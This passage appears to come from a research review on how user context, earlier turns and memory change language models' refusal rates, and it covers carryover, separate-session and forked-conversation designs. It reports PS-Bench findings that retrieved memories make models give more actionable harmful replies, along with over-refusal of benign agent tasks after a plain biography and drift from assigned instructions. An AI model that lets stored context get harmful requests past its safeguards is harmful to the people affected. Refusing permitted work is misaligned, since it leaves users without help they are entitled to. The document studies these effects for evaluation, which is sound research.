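The unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, made no clear difference on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered compliance on the other five models by 11.8 to 30.5 points. Each request was paired with five different unrelated openings, and the increase for Opus 5 was between 14 and 20 points with each of them, so no single pairing explains it. However, Opus 5 fully or partly declined only 81% of the opening requests, so its average includes conversations that began with an answer.

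The neutral opening question was on the same topic as the later request, but the refused opening request was on a different one, so comparing them mixes the effect of a refusal with the effect of changing the subject. Separating the two effects would require a condition that opens with an unrelated question the model answers. Jordan acknowledges that the study lacks this condition.

The requests were also unusual because Jordan selected ones that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Jordan then measured direct compliance again so that regression to the mean would not affect the comparison. Compliance with borderline requests is easier to shift in either direction, so a more varied set would probably show smaller effects. In a second run, six of the models received requests from public test sets that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Answering a neutral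 question first made no difference or slightly raised compliance, but an earlier refusal still lowered compliance on every model with at least 20 requests.

That includes Opus 5, whose compliance fell by about 17 points after an earlier refusal in this second run, having risen by nearly the same amount in the first. The second run's figure is imprecise because it comes from 30 requests asked once per condition, but it suggests that the direction of carryover can depend on the requests as well as the model.

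### How often a refusal changes without any history

Carryover has to be judged against how often replies change by chance in fresh sessions. Jordan took the requests that six models had refused once, left out the harmful ones, and sent each four more times in fresh sessions. The share of requests that got both refusals and answers across the four attempts was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol, 9.0% for GPT-5 mini, 10.1% for Opus 5, 11.0% for Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

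Most refusals in these test sets were stable. Few of the requests are close enough to the boundary for a small push to change the outcome, so the average carryover across a whole set could be modest even if it is large for borderline requests. But the shares depend heavily on the scoring. The two judges tended to disagree about the borderline replies, and Jordan's figures leave those replies out. Depending on how they are counted, the share for GPT-5.6 sol is between 1.1% and 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule, every model falls between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises against ranking the models by these numbers.

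In Jordan's initial screening of 7,664 prompts, Anthropic's safety classifier stopped 794 of those sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. Jordan logged the blocked requests separately because an earlier turn can't get a request past the classifier. Pooling both kinds of refusal will therefore show less carryover than counting only the model's own refusals.

### Why a standard correction would fail

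Carryover varies too much between models in Jordan's data for a researcher to measure it once and subtract it from every before-and-after result. Suppose that telling a model about the user's job lowers the chance of a refusal by 18 percentage points on both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. Suppose also that the first reply affects the second as much as an unrelated refusal did in Jordan's experiment, and that the two effects add up. On Haiku 4.5, carryover would add 30.5 points, so the researcher would see refusals rise by 12.5 points. On Opus 5, carryover would subtract 16.8 points, so refusals would appear to fall by almost 35. Subtracting the average carryover across all nine models would leave both results wrong.

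The assumptions behind this calculation are also doubtful. In a before-and-after experiment, the user makes the same request twice, and the first request may affect the second answer more than an unrelated request would. The effects of the first request and the user's job may also not be additive, because how much the job matters can depend on why the model refused the first time.

A usable correction would have to come from the same model and requests at about the same time, because providers can change eight of the nine models without renaming them. Jordan collected the data in August 2026. Measuring the correction would also require sessions that start with the personalizing context and in which the request hasn't already been made. Comparing those sessions with the first answers already gives the personalization effect, without any correction.

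### Consistency with the model's own reply

The most intuitive explanation for carryover is that a model stays consistent with what it has already written. Jordan suggests something similar, that the model continues the policy expressed in its previous turn. The best evidence comes from factual questions.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and in some conditions added advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and there was no advice.

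Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still responding to the question. When they attributed the visible answer to another model, the gap between visible and hidden answers disappeared. This suggests that authorship matters, not just the presence of an answer in the text.

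*Who Flips?* (2026) also supports this. Seven models read arguments against their answers, sometimes with a note saying that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session. All seven were more likely to change their answers when the note was included, by 7.1 points on average, although the arguments were identical.

In a refusal experiment, this kind of consistency would make a second refusal more likely after a first one. That fits the five models in Jordan's data that complied less after an unrelated refusal, but not Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. For those two, Jordan suggests a contrast effect, where a modest request looks more reasonable after an extreme one. That is possible, but consistency would increase refusals and contrast would reduce them, so together the two explanations can account for any result. Jordan notes that the mechanism is inferred from behavior alone.

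Neither explanation clearly accounts for the drop after an answered neutral question. Perhaps giving a factual answer leads the model to continue as a neutral source of information, which makes it less likely to name the worst advertising agency. This would also explain why there was no drop for requests that didn't ask for an opinion, but nobody has tested it.

A more direct test is to change the model's earlier replies while leaving the user's messages alone. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 completed conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. In a subset of 264 conversations, padding the replacement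 to the length of the original replies gave almost the same result, so the shorter transcript doesn't explain the change. The scores measure success at tasks such as programming and arithmetic rather than refusal, but they are evidence that a model's replies influence what follows, again in different directions for different models.

The influence can also be small. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that models often did about as well without their own earlier replies in the transcript. Many follow-up questions contain everything the model needs to answer them.

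A model that refuses at first may also help later in the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a question from a student of social media marketing about impersonating a celebrity online. The first replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the harmless information that the user needed. After follow-ups that explained the purpose, the total rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Thirteen of the 14 models provided more this way than when the user explained the purpose at the start. The total rose much less when the user only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk.

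This is similar to the case of the nurse who explains herself after a refusal, and it suggests that new information about the user can affect later replies more than the first reply does. However, the comparison favors the longer conversations because the total counts useful items from every turn, while the single reply had only one chance to provide them. A model could refuse several times, help once and still score well.

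### An internal refusal state

Simhi and colleagues propose an explanation based on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text as it processes it. They averaged the activations at the first word of each reply, separately for refusals and answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong factual answers. Across all models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They describe the model as geometrically trapped, meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is to move between them.

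The shuffled conversations are a problem for this account. The angles stayed about the same, at 69 degrees instead of 67 for Llama on SORRY-Bench, but the traces fell almost to 1, so a clear separation between refusing and answering is not enough to keep a model refusing. Differences between topics could also produce the correlation, since a behavior that depends strongly on the type of request may have a distinct internal state and long runs of the same reply. And when models went from refusing to answering on SORRY-Bench, their activations covered 94% of the angle on average, so little of the earlier state remained. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

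There is stronger evidence that refusal has a recognizable internal form. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct patterns for different kinds of refusal, such as declining harmful requests and questions that are too vague to answer. But strengthening any of these patterns made models refuse more in general, and the kinds of refusal shared a core set of internal features.

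*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals based on missing knowledge with refusals based on safety. Both moved the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction). Their differences became pronounced mainly in the later layers. This matters for Jordan's experiment because the direct refusals there were mostly based on missing knowledge, with the model saying it would only be guessing. If the two kinds share a mechanism, a refusal of one kind could plausibly make a refusal of the other kind more likely.

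Both studies used single prompts, however, so they show that a model enters a refusal state but do not test whether the state lasts into the next turn. Only the transcript carries over between turns, so an earlier refusal can recreate the state only through its text. The internal account therefore describes how the consistency explanation might work, more than it competes with it.

To test whether an earlier answer leads to a later refusal by changing the model's internal state, researchers would have to change that state at the later turn and see whether the refusal disappears. Li and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-14B on tasks that didn't involve refusal. Replacing an earlier reply that affected the later answer shifted the model's later activations more than replacing one that didn't. But shifting the activations back did not reliably undo the change in the answer, and no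 single internal signal worked across tasks.

### Changing the subject between the two requests

A researcher who has to stay in one conversation might put unrelated questions between the first asking and the second, but this may not remove the first answer's influence. Persistence nearly disappeared in the shuffled conversations, which seems to support the approach, but much of that drop may come from separating similar requests. In the same experiment, repeated questions drew mixed replies about as often with shuffled topics as with related ones. Jordan's unrelated refusals also changed compliance with the next request on seven of nine models, despite the change of topic.

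Putting unrelated turns between the two askings may not help much either. When Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time, the effect on the final score was almost unrelated to how far back the reply was. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest turn matters most, but their conversations never returned to an earlier request. In a before-and-after experiment, the second asking repeats the first word for word, so the old answer remains the most relevant text in the transcript however many other topics come between. None of these experiments put unrelated turns between two askings of the same request. The added turns could also have effects of their own, as Jordan's neutral questions did.

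## Comparing separate sessions

Carryover is hard to subtract, but a researcher can avoid it by using separate sessions, so that no session contains an earlier answer to the request. Any difference between the answers in two sessions then comes from chance or from the text the researcher supplied. Most of the work is making sure that this text differs only in the intended way.

### The procedure

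The researcher first fixes the requests and then writes the versions of the context, which should differ in only one element. For the dose question, "I'm a nurse on a medical ward" could be paired with "I'm a cook in a hospital kitchen", which is about as long and also mentions a job and a hospital. If the cook's version also mentioned a headache, a difference in refusals might come from the headache rather than the job.

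It's easy to change two elements without noticing. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, wrote 80 templates in which a speaker with one identity wants a joke about a target with another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the refusal rate for a wealthy person joking about a poor one differed by 67.5 percentage points from the rate for the reverse. But the swap changes both who tells the joke and whom it is about, so this figure doesn't show how much the speaker matters. Kim and colleagues therefore also sent the requests without naming a speaker and calculated

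speaker effect = P(refuse | speaker A, target B) − P(refuse | target B)

Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight than when the request named no speaker. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. These speakers are characters in the request, not the user, but comparing nurses with other users requires the same care.

Next, the researcher opens a fresh session for every combination of request, version and repetition. With 200 requests, two versions and five repetitions, that makes 2,000 sessions. Any memory feature has to be off, or one session could affect later ones.

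The researcher should also send the two versions of each request close together in time and in random order, so that any change to the model affects both about equally.

Whoever scores the answers should see the request and the answer but not the context, because a judge who knows the user is a nurse may read a guarded reply differently. This blinding is imperfect because some answers reveal the context, for example by opening with "As a nurse, you'll know".

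It also helps to record whether the model itself refused or one of the provider's filters blocked the request. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive caution, Jordan found that the safety classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of what looked like the model's caution came from the classifier. If adding the nurse sentence changes the total, researchers can use this record to tell whether the change came from the model, the filters or both.

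### What remains in the comparison

Separate sessions remove carryover, the visible comparison, and the appeal that follows a refusal, but the wording, length and placement of the context can still affect the result. The nurse sentence, for example, names a job, but it also makes the prompt longer and more personal and puts text before the request.

With p, R and C defined as before, let K be another sentence about the user, equally long and in the same place, that has no bearing on the request. Then

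p(C, R) − p(R) = [p(C, R) − p(K, R)] + [p(K, R) − p(R)]

The first bracket is the effect of the nurse sentence's content, and the second is the effect of having any such sentence. Their sum is d_i, the personalization effect. Both effects apply to a user whose stored profile contains the sentence, so a company that wants to know how its profiles change refusals can measure d_i directly. To support a claim about how a model treats nurses, researchers need to estimate the first bracket separately, because comparing the nurse sentence with no sentence measures only the sum.

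### How much a plain biography does

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Caglar Yildirim measured both parts. The study uses AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for agents (models that work through several steps with tools such as search), and each task has a harmful and a benign form. Eight models received every task under three conditions:

- the task alone
- the task after a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels
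- the task after the same biography with one more sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

A judge model that didn't see the biographies marked a task as refused if the agent declined at any point in the run. For three of the models, the table gives the share of benign tasks that each one refused.

| Model | No biography | Plain biography | Biography with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
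| Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Between the first and last columns, refusals rose by 18.2 percentage points for Opus and 13.1 for Haiku. The plain biography accounts for 10.2 of the 18.2 points and 8.5 of the 13.1, more than half of each increase. Without the middle column, researchers would have attributed both increases entirely to the mental health condition.

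Because every task appears in every condition, Yildirim could use the exact McNemar test. This test uses only the discordant pairs, the tasks refused in one condition and answered in the other. Its p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as those pairs. When the disclosure was added to Opus's plain biography, refusals rose by a net 14 tasks (p = 0.013), which is consistent with 21 tasks changing from answered to refused and 7 changing the other way.

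With eight models, one may well produce a low p-value by chance. Yildirim corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The correction raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.100 for Opus and from 0.077 to 0.307 for Haiku, so neither model shows a reliable effect of the disclosure beyond that of the plain biography. The effect of the plain biography remained significant for both. None of the other six models refused significantly more benign tasks in either biography condition than with no biography.

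The disclosure may still have an effect. The estimate for Opus is 8.0 points, not far below the 10.2 for the plain biography, and 176 tasks are too few to distinguish a moderate effect from none. The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of tasks, as they would if each agent attempted each task once per condition. Some of the 28 discordant pairs may therefore be due to chance, and only repeated runs could show which tasks the disclosure affects.

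The harmful tasks leave less room for refusals to increase, since Opus refused 94.3% of them without a biography. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% without a biography, 56.8% with the plain one and 61.9% with the disclosure. Again, only the first increase was significant after correction.

In a follow-up with three models, Yildirim replaced the disclosure with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". Neither sentence changed refusals significantly compared with the plain biography. The follow-up didn't include Opus or Haiku, so we don't know whether their extra refusals were specific to mental health or would follow any sentence about health.

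The follow-up also shows that whether a result is significant after correction can depend on the number of tests. On benign tasks, the mental health disclosure lowered task completion scores by 5.0 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2. Neither drop was significant in the main analysis of eight models, but the follow-up reports the same drops as significant because it corrects for only three models.

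It is unclear why a plain biography would make a model refuse harmless tasks. Yildirim suggests that the disclosure may have its effect because the model treats vulnerable users more strictly, because a safety layer reacts to keywords, or because the biography competes with the instruction. Only the last explanation applies easily to a user who likes movies and travel. The model might also treat a biography unrelated to the task as the start of an attempt to manipulate it, though the study didn't test this. Both biography conditions also contain the line "Here is what I want you to do:", which is missing when there is no biography. Even in this careful comparison, then, the step from no biography to a plain one changes more than the user's description.

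### Drawing personas and wordings at random

Yildirim's main results come from one biography in one wording. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) combined 15 personas, such as a Muslim person or a transgender man, with nine wordings and three text classification tasks. They tested 16 small and medium-sized open models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5, which are now fairly old. Covering every combination of persona and wording would have taken 135 prompts per text for each model, so they drew ten combinations at random for each text.

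Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They conclude that persona effects have been overestimated and may be due to other factors.

This ranking depends on which models are in the sample. When the task was to judge whether a text is offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refused none, and almost any other factor looks small next to that range. Someone who uses a single model never encounters that variation, and within one model, personas can matter a lot. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts that mentioned a persona and none of those that didn't. The refusal rate also varied by persona. Averaged over all models and the two more sensitive tasks, it was 14.7% for a Black person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

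The low rank of wording is also misleading. Three of the nine wordings let the model answer freely, and the other six allowed only a label. With the free wordings, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%, compared with 17.3% and 13.2% over all nine. Since the free wordings made up about a third of the prompts, they must account for nearly all of these two models' refusals. In either model, the persona effect would have been almost absent from a study that used only label wordings and three times the average in one that used only free wordings.

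These results are weaker evidence about whether models refuse users because of who they are. The prompts are questions about how a person with a given identity would label a text, and a model may decline to speak for Muslims but still help a Muslim user. The scoring is also crude because it counts any reply that begins with "no," as a refusal, although such a reply could directly answer "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as…?"

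A researcher can combine the two approaches by writing several forms of the context, such as "I'm a nurse", "I work as a nurse" and "Speaking as a nurse", and drawing one at random for each request. If the comparison session uses the same form with "cook" in place of "nurse", the two sessions still differ only in the occupation, and the average no longer depends on a single wording.

### Memories selected by software

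In assistants with memory, the software selects what the model reads about the user. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built PS-Bench to test such assistants in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They fed the chat histories of ten fictional users into five memory systems, which stored information from the chats and retrieved three memories for each new request. The requests were 750 harmful ones from public test sets and some new ones about private data. For comparison, the models also received every request with the same general instructions but no information about the user.

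The outcome is the share of replies that accept the harmful premise and give details someone could act on. A vague reply counts as safe even if the model never declined, so this share and the refusal rate don't necessarily add up to 100%. Two annotators who knew neither the model nor the condition checked 160 replies, and the automatic judge's verdicts matched the human ones on 96.3%.

| Model | Harmful replies without memories | With memories, lowest to highest of the five systems |
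|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memories made harmful replies more common in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, or 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points.

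The smallest of these effects is uncertain. The rates with memories are averages over ten users, while the rates without memories appear to come from a single pass through the requests. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for GPT-4o mini without memories is 19.0% instead of 23.1%. This unexplained gap is larger than the 3.7-point effect. Since every comparison for a model uses the same baseline, the baseline should get at least as many repetitions as the other conditions.

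Information about the user made models more cautious in Yildirim's study but less cautious in Guo and colleagues' study. The content of the information could explain the difference. Guo and colleagues argue that a memory can make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, the assistant treats a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires because the user has gone on hiking trips. The user biography in Yildirim's study contained nothing that would make any of the tasks look innocent. Guo and colleagues also added conversations about one theme, such as depression or money trouble, to some of the histories. Harmful replies then rose mainly in the categories related to that theme, which supports their explanation.

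The amount of memory seems to matter too. With GPT-4o mini and one of the memory systems, the share of harmful replies rose from 25.1% with one retrieved memory to 31.2% with ten. The increase could come from the extra text or from the greater chance that one of the memories fits the request. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no condition with the same number of unrelated memories.

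*Remembered as Brief* did include such a condition. A long memory of 18 ordinary entries raised one model's rate of missing information from 16% to 40%. With one revealing entry among them, the rate was 63%. About half of the total increase came from the long memory, similar to the split for Opus and Haiku in Yildirim's study.

### Where the context is placed

A researcher can put the nurse sentence in the system message, at the start of the request or in an earlier turn, and the choice may change the result. The most detailed evidence is about agreement rather than refusal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a fictional user. They measured inappropriate agreement, in which the model goes along with a claim it should have corrected or questioned. Context that makes a model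 more agreeable could also make it refuse less often, but this study can't show whether it does.

The 13 conditions combined two kinds of context. One was a profile of the user, a paragraph in the system message. The other was an earlier conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), placed between the profile and the final message. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the final message alone.

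| Earlier conversation | Without the user's profile | With the user's profile | Added by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 | +6.97 |
| Math, science and coding questions | −1.45 | +2.42 | +3.87 |
| The same user's past chats | +1.70 | +3.53 | +1.82 |

The profile had its largest effect when it came directly before the question. With 32,000 tokens of technical conversation in between, the effect was 44% smaller, and with the user's own chats it was 74% smaller. The effect of a profile without any conversation varied between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

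Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the profile's effect weakened when a conversation was added. The profile may lose influence as more text separates it from the question, or the user's chats may already contain what the profile says. Their data don't establish the cause. The profile always came at the beginning, so adding a conversation increased both its distance from the question and the total length of the text. None of the 13 conditions kept the conversation and moved the profile to the end of it, which would isolate the effect of placement.

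The study also included the profile of a very different person, which raised agreement by only 0.35 points. That increase is not distinguishable from zero, so the mere presence of a profile had little effect on average. In Yildirim's study, however, a generic biography accounted for more than half of the change in refusals in two models. Researchers therefore can't assume they know the effect of generic text about a user and have to measure it for their own outcome and models.

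Placement can also change by accident. Some chat formats merge two consecutive user messages into one, which would attach the context to the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prevented this by inserting a short assistant message where necessary. Someone who sends the nurse sentence as a separate message also has to decide whether to insert a reply. A reply such as "Thanks for letting me know" adds text that the model reads, so the comparison session needs the same reply after its own sentence.

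### Pasted biographies and real personalization

The main objection to this design is that it puts a user's biography at the top of an empty chat, while real personalization usually builds up over many conversations. A user mentions the ward in March and a night shift in May. The software stores some of this and retrieves a part that seems relevant months later, after the model has answered hundreds of other messages. Yildirim acknowledges that real agents may get such information from structured memory or retrieval, and that this could change the effects.

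The objection is weakest for products that load a stored profile into each new chat, because the first request then comes right after the profile, much as in the experiment. It is stronger for long conversations and for memories that build up over time.

Longer prefixes partly address this limitation. The memory systems in PS-Bench selected memories from long chat histories, so the models read the kind of text a product might supply. The past chats in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study averaged 226 messages. In both studies, every model still answered each request only once per session.

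The longer prefixes also suggest that the objection is right about the size of the effect, at least for agreement. A profile added 6.97 points in an empty session but only 1.82 after the user's own chats. The chats and the profile together raised agreement by 3.53 points. If refusal behaves similarly, pasting a biography into an empty session will overstate the effect for a user with a long history. No comparable experiment has tested this for refusal.

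Context length can also affect the results. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. In preliminary runs, performance began to drop markedly at around 100,000 tokens and then quickly approached zero. An agent that loses track of its task hasn't refused it, so the scoring has to distinguish the two. The versions with and without the personal information should also be equally long.

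Part of the objection remains however long the prefix is. The histories in these studies are synthetic, and the models being tested didn't write the replies in them. This may matter, because the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested kept their own answers far more often than wrong answers planted in their place. PS-Bench tests each harmful request on its own, so it can't detect a feedback loop that Guo and colleagues suggest could occur, in which a permissive reply enters the memory and makes the next one more likely.

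To include the model's own replies, the researcher has to run the conversation with the model first. Each run produces a different conversation, so a fair comparison has to start both versions from the same conversation, for example by copying it just before the personal information appears.

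## Asking in a copy of the conversation

Every API call contains the whole transcript, so a researcher can copy a conversation by resending its earlier messages with a new final one. The forked design makes the test request in two such copies, one taken before the personalizing context is introduced and one after, so neither answer becomes part of the original conversation.

### How a fork works

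For the dose question, the steps are:

1. Run the conversation up to a chosen turn and save the transcript.
2. Copy the transcript, add the dose question to the copy and let the model answer.
3. Record the answer and discard the copy.
4. Return to the original, which doesn't contain the question, and continue it with the nurse sentence and the model's reply to that sentence.
5. Save the longer transcript and repeat steps 2 and 3.

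Let H be the conversation up to the chosen turn. The table shows what the model reads before each scored answer.

| Design | Before the answer without context | Before the answer with context |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | H → dose question | H → dose question → first answer → nurse sentence → dose question |
| Forked | H → dose question | H → nurse sentence → model's reply → dose question |

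With R for the request and C for the nurse sentence and the reply to it, the forked design estimates

p(H, C, R) − p(H, R)

The first term doesn't include the first answer, so that answer can't influence the second. This removes the carryover that changed compliance by up to 30 percentage points in Jordan's data. It also means that the request isn't visibly repeated and can't come across as an appeal against a refusal.

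If H is empty, the formula becomes p(C, R) − p(R), which is the separate-session design. A fork is therefore a separate session that starts with a shared history. That history can greatly change the measured effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of agreement, a user profile had about a quarter of its usual effect when the user's past chats followed it.

The second answer still comes one turn later than the first. To avoid this, the researcher can make two copies of the conversation at the same point, add the nurse sentence to one and the hospital cook sentence to the other, and ask the dose question in both. This doesn't work when a user reveals a job gradually, over twenty messages about shifts and patients, because there is no single sentence to swap. The researcher then has to copy the conversation before and after those messages, so the comparison also includes everything else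 said in between.

One copy gives one answer, which may be due to chance, so each point in the conversation needs several copies. In an invented example, a model refuses the dose question in 14 of 20 copies before the nurse sentence and 6 of 20 after it, a drop of 40 percentage points. In another conversation, it refuses in 2 of 20 copies at both points, perhaps because the user had already asked about patients' charts. More copies make the estimate for a single conversation more precise, but researchers need several conversations to see how far the effect depends on what came before.

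### An early version

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, used copies of a conversation to test whether chatbots keep following their instructions. They gave each of two instances of a model its own system message, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed test question, and had the model answer again. For the French instruction, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

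Since the dialogue had already finished, no test answer could affect it. The eight measurements came from the same conversation, but none included the question or answer from another. This also shows that a saved transcript works just as well as copying a conversation while it is running, as long as the same model is still available.

Li and colleagues found that, across 200 dialogues, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the one given to its conversation partner. They also found drift in GPT-3.5. Both models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the method.

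### Forks in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent use of this method in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who had worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, to test whether a model keeps its usual manner after hours of such work. For example, many models say they don't have preferences when asked about their favorite programming language in a fresh chat, but may name Python after a long session.

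For the main comparison, they chose one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is a single message from the user or the agent. They cut it at 12 positions between steps 100 and 8,800. At each position, they copied the preceding text, added a question, sent it to 23 models from ten organizations, recorded the answers and discarded the copies. They chose this over asking within the session because "an in-line probe would alter that state and confound drift with measurement effects." "State" here means the files that the agent is editing, its unfinished tool calls and its history.

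The model also answered each question after a filler text, meaningless Latin-style prose with the same number of characters and the same turn structure as the real session. The filler controls for prompt length, which can change answers regardless of content. A judge model saw only the question and the answer, and scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant manner. Drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. The table shows five of the 23 models, with averages over five coding questions and all 12 positions.

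| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 2.20 | 1.70 | +0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after the filler, which left little room for a drop, so it may look more stable than it is. Of the 22 models that were asked simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 showed no drift on them, which suggests that the change is specific to questions that invite a personal answer.

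The drift also didn't build up steadily. Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 points after a single step. Coding agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. Across 169 of these summaries in the full collection, summarizing changed the drift by only 0.03 points on average.

These results concern the assistant's manner, and none of the questions was a request that a cautious model might refuse. Ding and colleagues warn against using the scores to call one model safer than another. The study is useful here for its method, and several of its checks apply directly to refusal.

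Ding and colleagues found about the same drift when they replaced the real session with a shuffled version or an unrelated session. So the change came from reading real coding work of any kind, not from that session's particular history. A refusal study that compared a nurse's chat history with filler would have the same ambiguity, because any real conversation might lower refusals. It would need a third arm that used another user's real history of the same length.

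Other checks show that small samples are unreliable. In one audit, each model answered five questions once after each kind of text, at a single position. Two judges both measured DeepSeek V3's drift as −1.00, but with 25 answers to each question they measured +0.44 and +0.54. For Haiku 4.5, one judge measured +0.80 and the other −0.20, but with 25 answers to each question both measured more than +0.8. Missing or cut-off output also contributed to the early errors. Discarding the copies prevents carryover but doesn't reduce random variation in the answers.

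The choice of judge also affected the average over all 57 sessions. Sonnet 5's average drift was 0.165 points with the main judge, but ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five judges. Later tests on newer models showed much larger differences between models, with a drift of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

A question asked in a copy of the conversation can also seem out of place. Ding and colleagues put a line before theirs asking the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. Without this line, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.26 points higher after the real session, but the gap between the real session and the filler remained. A sudden question about medicine doses in the middle of a coding session might look like a test to the model, so a refusal study should either choose a point where the question fits or use the same introduction in every copy.

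Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 produced the main session, so nearly all of the 23 models read another model's replies in place of their own. The results therefore show how models react to a transcript they are given. Ding and colleagues say that drift in sessions the models produced themselves remains untested for all 23.

### How much the history changes an answer

Forking takes more work than opening an empty session, and it is worthwhile only if the earlier conversation affects the answer. Tannenbaum (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Final Prompt* with 180 real conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public research dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered the user's last message three times, once with the full conversation, once with no history, and once with a summary of at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summaries hadn't seen the last message, so it couldn't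 tailor them to it.

A second model judged whether the answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does. A different recommendation counted, but a different tone or level of detail didn't. The percentages are weighted to represent the 1,928 conversations that Tannenbaum sampled from.

| Comparison with the full-history answer | Share of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
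| Material difference, no history | 44.7% | 33.8% to 56.1% |
| Material difference, summary only | 30.8% | 20.2% to 42.1% |
| Clarification or refusal changed, no history | 14.4% | 8.0% to 22.0% |

Tannenbaum sampled each condition only once, so these percentages include differences that would appear between two answers to the same full conversation. For instance, a model asked twice to recommend a laptop may name two different ones. Sampling a second answer with the full history would measure this variation. If the two full-history answers differed materially in, for example, 20% of cases, much less of the 44.7% would be due to the missing history.

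Comparing removed history with summarized history is less exposed to this problem, because chance affects both equally. If the history made no difference, both should produce the same share of material differences. Instead, the share was 13.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the history removed (interval 4.9 to 24.1). Answers with full history also satisfied the request better, averaging 3.80 out of 4 compared with 3.31 without history. So the history does matter, though we can't tell from this study how often.

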